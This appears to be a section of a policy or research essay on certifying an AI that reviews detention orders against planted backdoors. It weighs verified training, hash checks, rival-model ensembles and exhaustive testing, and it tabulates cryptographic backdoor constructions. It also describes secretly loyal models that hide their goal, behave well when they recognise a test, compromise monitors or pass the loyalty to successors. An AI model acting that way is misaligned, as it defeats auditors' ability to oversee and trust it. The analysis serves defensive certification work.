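Comparing a model with its original is much easier than looking for a backdoor. The inspectorate doesn't need to know what a backdoor looks like or how clean models vary, because it has a single file to compare against. Changing even one bit of a file changes its hash, so if the hashes match, the files are the same for all practical purposes. The comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original, so the original must come from a verified training run.

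Legitimate updates also change the hash. Microsoft recommends comparing each new version with the model it came from, since ordinary fine-tuning alters the weights broadly while edits of this kind make large changes in a few places. Concentrated changes are a useful warning sign, but an attacker who knew about this check might spread them more widely. It would be safer to treat every update as a new training run, with its own fixed data, seed and replay. If the office compresses the model to make it run faster, the inspectorate can repeat the compression and compare the hashes.

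The office must also run the certified file. A compromised computer could display the right hash while running a different model. Liang and colleagues describe existing zero-knowledge systems that prove a committed model produced a particular output, and the office could attach such a proof to each decision. More simply, the office could give the prisoners' rights association its own copy of the model to rerun the archived orders. If the office had secretly used another model to let a marked order through, the certified copy would block that order and expose the switch.

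### What a verified history leaves open

A model can pass all these checks and still have a backdoor it learned from data everyone approved. Donaghy and colleagues say that an exact audit shows which data went into a model but doesn't remove the biases in that data. It doesn't remove poisoned examples either. If the approved data is poisoned, the clean models in the bound at the start of this section would themselves belong to *B*.

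Verification still narrows the ways a backdoor could have been planted. Kaneko's result applies only to backdoors planted through the labels, and a verified run provides much of the evidence that nothing else was changed. If someone later finds a trigger phrase, the inspectorate can also search the fixed dataset for every document that contains it, trace who supplied those documents, and retrain without them.

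A training recipe that comes from the suspect is harder to deal with. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, verified training handles the case where the company provides only computing power. A company that also provides the expertise chooses the architecture, the settings and how the data is prepared, and it could design the backdoor into those choices. Everyone could then follow the recipe faithfully and still produce a model with a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this case to future work in their 2022 paper. The state could insist on a recipe that independent researchers had published before the contract was announced, but it might get a less capable model and would lose some of the expertise it wanted to buy.

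Finally, the chips may be compromised. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes a backdoor split between a model and the hardware that runs it. So little of the backdoor is in the model that leading defences miss it. Replaying the training on processors from several manufacturers could expose a chip that had altered the weights, but not one that interferes only when the police office runs the model. To detect that interference, the association would also have to rerun the archived orders on different hardware.

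## What the results mean for certifying an AI that enforces rights

Public random numbers and a replayed training run would stop some known backdoors but not others. The table compares the main constructions. "All weights" means the proof holds even against an efficient inspector who reads every number in the model.

| Construction | Models covered | Inspector's access | Assumption | What the attacker gains | What defeats it |
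|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature circuit (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) | Any model whose input has room for a signature | Queries only | One-way functions exist | Any output on any input | Finding the circuit in the weights, or overwriting the signature field |
| Cosine features (same paper) | Networks with one random hidden layer | All weights and the training data | Lattice problems are hard | The opposite answer on nearly any input | Random numbers the maker didn't choose |
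| ReLU features (same paper) | One random hidden layer and a trained threshold | All weights | Sparse PCA is hard | "Yes" instead of "no" | Random numbers the maker didn't choose |
| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer and later layers that roughly preserve distances | All weights and unlimited computing power | None for hiding the key; lattice problems for keeping outsiders from matching it | Different inputs with nearly equal outputs | Random numbers the maker didn't choose |
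| Altered last layers (Choudhary and colleagues) | Trained image classifiers | All weights | Sparse PCA is hard, and noisy models count as clean | A category of the maker's choice | Refusing noisy weights, if an inspector can recognise them |
| Obfuscated lock (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Nearly any trained network, once obfuscated | All weights | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist | A chosen output, or a switch to a second model | Refusing obfuscated models |
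| Punctured program (Christiano and colleagues) | General Boolean circuits | The whole circuit and the triggering input | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist | A changed answer on one randomly drawn input | Allowing only efficiently learnable classes |
| Poisoned labels (Kaneko) | Any model trained on labelled examples | All weights and labelled triggers | None | A set response to inputs that fit a learnable rule | Relearning the rule from the labelled triggers |

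Poisoned labels are the exception in this list, because Kaneko proved that a backdoor made with them can't have cryptographic protection. In the constructions that stay undetected when someone reads the weights, the maker replaces something random or unreadable with something that looks the same but depends on a secret. Triggers also have to be rare in ordinary data.

The constructions differ in how the secret gets into the system, and Kaneko lists six routes: the labels, training inputs designed around the secret, the random numbers, the weights themselves, a secret supplied when the model runs, and an outside service that the model consults. An outside service would leave nothing suspicious in the weights. For example, the reviewer could send each order to the company's server for a "format check", and the server could check the signature and return the result. Kaneko excludes such systems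 from the theorem and treats them as a matter of controlling network connections. The police office should therefore run the reviewer on a computer that can't contact the company.

### Which constructions fit the detention reviewer

The reviewer in the detention case reads orders and their attachments, so it would probably be a language model, and the inspectorate holds its weights. The signature circuit would work on such a model, but its proof of undetectability doesn't cover an inspector who can read the weights. The single-layer networks are too simple for the task, and a frozen first layer that compresses heavily would lose the details of a warrant. The result on image classifiers might apply to a component that sorts scanned pages, if the inspectorate accepts noisy weights. Poisoned examples are the most realistic threat, but no theorem guarantees that they would go undetected.

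Only the obfuscated lock applies to a language model of this kind when inspectors have full access to the weights, and only if the inspectorate accepts obfuscated models. If the tender documents let the company choose the format, it could submit a model with a backdoor that no efficient inspector can detect, at least once obfuscation becomes practical. If the documents require plain weights, no published proof shows that a backdoor in the reviewer would be undetectable, but the inspectorate still needs evidence for whatever it certifies.

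### "No exception exists", from the weights alone

The most ambitious certificate would guarantee that the model outputs "block" for every order without a warrant. It is attractive because people could rely on it even if no one at the company were honest.

If a class of models has undetectable backdoors, the certification lemma implies that an efficient certifier that never passes a model with an exception must also reject almost every clean one.

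The company could supply a mathematical proof along with the model. The lemma doesn't apply then, because the inspectorate receives more than the weights, and a dishonest company can't prove a false statement. But the proof would require a model with no exceptions at all, including unintended ones. Someone would also have to define "order without a warrant" precisely enough for a proof to refer to it. A definition that decided the question for every possible scanned page would almost be a program that does the reviewer's job.

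The state can obtain this certificate for part of the system by writing the warrant check as ordinary code and letting an order pass only if both the code and the network allow it. Anything hidden in the network can then block more orders, but it can't let through one that the code rejects. The code could look up the warrant in the court's register, but it couldn't determine whether the warrant's wording covers the reason for the detention. That decision would be left to the network, where a hidden exception could still affect it. People would also have to trust the clerks who keep the register, the programmers who reviewed the code, and whoever makes sure that the office runs that code.

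### "Exceptions are rarer than one in *n*", from testing

A more modest certificate would read: *on warrantless orders drawn from this distribution, the model errs less than once in a million, with 95 per cent confidence*. Issuing it would require about three million test orders without an error. Most real orders have warrants, so the inspectorate would have to make the test orders, perhaps by removing the warrants from genuine files.

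Such a certificate is sound whatever the company has hidden, but it guarantees little to any one person. In a country of 10 million residents, each equally likely to appear in a test order, a model that gave nine of them no protection would have an error rate of 0.9 in a million. A certificate that the rate is below one in a million would still be true. Such a certificate also doesn't cover orders that the police or the company write for a purpose, because those aren't drawn at random.

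The public would have to trust whoever drew and labelled the sample, and trust the office to run the model that the inspectorate tested. The sample also has to stay secret until the company has handed over the weights. Removing the warrants must not leave traces, such as gaps in the page numbers, that distinguish test orders from real ones. Otherwise a model could behave well only on the tests.

### "The weights result from this public run", from provenance

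The third certificate would state that these weights are the output of this code, run on this data with this seed. Replaying every step of the training run supports this claim well, and the claim can be checked without defining a warrantless order. But it covers only how the model was trained, so it can be true whatever behaviour the agreed run produces.

This certificate spreads trust over more people than the others do. At least one party to the coin flip must be honest, and at least one competent auditor must replay the training run. Someone must also have checked the data and the training recipe, and the hardware must work as its makers claim. *AI Integrity* (2026) compares what different attackers can do. Company insiders and misaligned AI systems may have direct access to the training infrastructure and data. Foreign states can break into networks, recruit insiders or compromise suppliers,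 while terrorists are mostly limited to poisoning public datasets. A full replay would expose an insider's edit to the weights, but not a poisoned document in the agreed data.

In the detention case, the state also belongs on the list, since its police may want exceptions. If the inspectorate and the company both answer to the interior minister, their certificate would provide little assurance, even if each followed the protocol. The prisoners' rights association therefore needs its own copy of the data as well as its part in the coin flip.

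### Exceptions that nobody planted

An honest training run can produce a model that allows some orders that lack a warrant. For example, the training examples may contain few warrants in a minority language, so the model may accept almost any official-looking page in that language. Nobody intended the exception, and every auditor who repeated the run would get the same weights.

Some exceptions may exist that nobody can find. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that, by their theorem, every network that meets their conditions, even a clean one, contains pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs that no efficient algorithm can find. If a reviewer compared orders by the outputs of such a network, false matches would exist even though nobody held a key to them. A provenance certificate can therefore support the claim that nobody chose the exceptions, but not the claim that there are none.

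An unplanned exception also becomes a concealed one once somebody discovers it and keeps quiet. Suppose the model wrongly allows one reworded order in a million, and a dishonest officer submits one attempt per second. He would need about 12 days on average to find one that works, and the office's log would contain about a million blocked orders. With a private copy of the weights, he could search unobserved and use the weights to guide the search. Verifying provenance creates this risk, because the auditors who replay the training run end up with such a copy. The inspectorate could limit replay to a few auditors with opposed interests, or publish everything and invite outsiders to report errors. Publishing is safer only if the office can correct errors faster than the police can exploit them.

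### Must the risk be assumed?

Goldwasser and colleagues concluded from their 2022 results that whenever an untrusted party trains a classifier, "the risks associated with a potential planted backdoor must be assumed". They considered the results decisive evidence against current ways of holding a supplier accountable.

On a weaker reading, the results are warnings about particular designs. A public body can set terms that an ordinary customer can't. It can refuse every design that the white-box proofs cover, prescribe the architecture and the file format, and require a replayable training run that uses public random numbers.

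A defender of the strong reading can answer that the list of vulnerable designs has kept growing, and that the lack of a proof that a design is vulnerable isn't evidence that it's safe. Some of the designs on the list are also ordinary. Bogdanov and colleagues stress that cryptographic functions usually need careful construction and that small changes tend to break them. Yet they found the necessary hardness in random compression, a standard tool that nobody designed for secrecy, and they suspect that other compressing matrices would also work. An inspectorate that prescribes the whole procedure also concedes the main point, because it then relies on how the company made the model instead of on what it can learn from the weights.

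Certification has never had to rely on the finished product alone. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) proposes verified training as a remedy. The existence of a risk also doesn't establish how large it is. A backdoor in the detention model requires people willing to plant it, use it and stay silent, and every order marked to trigger it leaves a document in an archive.

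For the detention reviewer, the strong reading is more useful for deciding what a certificate may claim, and the weaker one for procurement. The inspectorate has no argument showing that an ordinary language model's weights can't hide an exception, so it shouldn't certify that they don't. It can still write the rules under which the company trains the model, and the theorems don't make that power useless. But the power is weaker if the state depends on the company's expertise to write the rules.

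### A list of names needs no cryptography

A concealed exception can work without a key or a marked document, as the secret whitelist of favoured taxpayers does in the 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues. Eve, the fictional company that supplies the screening model, could also include a blacklist of people whom human auditors will probably investigate, however honest their returns are.

A detention model could have a list of journalists whom it lets the police detain without a warrant. Nobody has to do anything to activate the list, and the journalists on it may not know it exists. The company fixes the list in advance, whereas a backdoor lets its owner choose new targets later.

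A model's ordinary errors can make a list of favoured taxpayers hard to detect. Eve's model is right 90 per cent of the time, so one wrongly approved return doesn't prove that it has such a list. Repeated wrong approvals for the same taxpayer would be more suspicious, but a model without a list might also misjudge the same unusual business every year.

A backdoor that uses a simple list of names is much easier to find than one that uses a digital signature, because the inspectorate can test every name. It could take one warrantless order, insert the name of each of the 10 million residents in turn, and see whom the model fails to protect. At a tenth of a second per order, 100 processors would finish in under three hours. If the model made 1,000 ordinary mistakes among these orders, the inspectorate could repeat the test with differently worded orders. Most ordinary mistakes should change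 with the wording, while the model would keep failing to protect the people on the list.

The test gets much harder if the exception depends on a combination of facts. Suppose a name triggers the exception only on orders from a particular one of 500 police stations in a particular week of the year. There are then 260 billion combinations for each wording, and the same processors would need about eight years. A few more conditions would make an exhaustive search infeasible, even without cryptography. Leaving irrelevant fields out of the model's input would remove much of this difficulty, since the reviewer rarely needs to know which station sent an order.

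### AI systems with secret loyalties

Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has considered a broader danger than single exceptions. Its 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson and co-authors, lists hard-to-detect secret loyalties among the factors that could help a small group seize power. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. It also mentions a deployed model that regularly looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behaviour alone doesn't show a secret loyalty, because Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* requires that someone caused the loyalty intentionally.

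The post *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais* explains that Kwon and colleagues sort loyalties by the range of conditions under which a loyalty affects the model's behaviour and by how far the model chooses its own actions. A signature backdoor that turns "block" into "allow" is narrow on both measures. The post's author worries most about models that are broad on at least one.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, by Davidson, describes an extreme case with no password, in which the model always pursues a hidden goal and uses its full understanding of the situation to do so. Davidson thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. As *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* summarises the scenario, secretly loyal systems would tamper with their successors' training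 to give them the same loyalty.

The undetectability theorems don't directly apply here, because they rely on triggers that hardly ever occur in ordinary data. A loyalty that is active all the time could show up in averages. Suppose a detention model wrongly allowed 1.2 per cent of warrantless orders against opposition members and 1.0 per cent of those against everyone else. A standard test would need about 43,000 orders from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But the inspectorate would have to know which groups to compare, and a model with good judgment might not act on its loyalty when it recognised a test.

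Experiments suggest that even narrow loyalties are hard to find by questioning the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained secretly loyal models at three sizes and gave auditors five levels of access and information. Auditors did better when they knew the principal, but they still caught few of the models. Monitoring the training data reliably identified the poisoned examples. This supports ranking evidence of provenance ahead of evidence from testing, as the three certificates suggest, but it doesn't show that data monitoring would catch an attacker who designed the examples to evade it.

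A longer post, also called *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, says that good monitoring of a disloyal model in use could restrict it to subtle, low-stakes actions. But an attacker with access to the training pipeline could also compromise the monitor. The post cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, with so little loss of robustness that red-teaming could miss it. If the inspectorate buys its monitor from the company that built the reviewer, both may have the same hidden exception.

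### Institutions designed to last

Certification matters more the longer the certified system will stay in charge. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed specification of values perfectly. Institutions built on AGI could then pursue those values competently for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

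Their claim is about what would be feasible, and it applies to a wide variety of values, good or bad. Perfectly preserving a system helps only if the original was right, because a concealed exception would be preserved too. If nobody can change the system, people also lose the usual remedy of discovering a marked order, exposing the backdoor and replacing the model.

A backdoor that is undetectable today can become detectable later, because computational undetectability lasts only as long as the underlying problem stays hard. If someone learned to solve lattice problems in 2060, inspectors could search archived weights for the key to a cosine-feature backdoor. This wouldn't help with a backdoor in the compressing first layer, because clean models contain keys there too. A long-lived institution should therefore keep every version of its weights and every order, schedule new inspections, and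 let an outside body keep the power to replace the system.

### Agreement among rival makers

The state could buy three models instead of looking for a single trustworthy one. The company, a foreign competitor and the prisoners' rights association would each train a reviewer, and an order would pass only if all three allowed it. A signature that triggers the company's backdoor would have no effect on the other two models, which would probably block the order.

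Suppose each honest model wrongly allows one warrantless order in 1,000, independently of the others. If approval must be unanimous, a marked order gets through only when both honest models make a mistake, which has a probability of one in a million. Under a majority vote, one mistake is enough, and the probability rises to about one in 500. Unanimity is therefore much safer when the main danger is a wrongful detention, but it blocks more lawful orders. If each model blocks 1 per cent of lawful orders by mistake, the three together block nearly 3 per cent. An office with 100,000 lawful orders a year would have to send about 3,000 of them to a judge.

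Disagreement between the models also makes a backdoor risky to use. Each time the company marks an order, its own model allows what the others block, and the order goes into a file of disputed cases. Investigators wouldn't know at once that the order was marked, because ordinary errors look similar. But they would have the order itself and could ask why one model kept making exceptions for the same officer.

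Having one honest participant gives a weaker guarantee here than in the three-party coin flip, because an honest participant's model still makes mistakes. An attacker with a copy of that model can search for those mistakes, and inputs designed to fool one model often fool others trained for the same task.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If one warrantless order in 10,000 is so misleading that every model allows it, the three fail together at least that often. That is 100,000 times the one in a billion that independent errors would give. The models may also share a cause of failure that someone planted:

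- All three makers may train on the same public web pages. The few hundred poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a simple backdoor could then teach one trigger to all three models.
- They may start from the same base model, or train on answers from the same commercial system.
- A single program may scan the orders and pass the text to all three. An exception in that program would deceive every reviewer at once.
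- The makers may collude, or the government may put pressure on all of them. Rival companies that depend on the same ministry for contracts may not be rivals in the relevant sense.

Provenance records can expose some of these links. If each maker publishes hashes of its data files and starting weights, the inspectorate can check for exact overlap, though it would need the files themselves to find near-copies. It could then require at least one model with a separate origin, trained on orders that the association had collected itself. That model might be less accurate than the others, but under unanimity it could still block an order by itself. The company would then have to find a marked order that this model also allowed.
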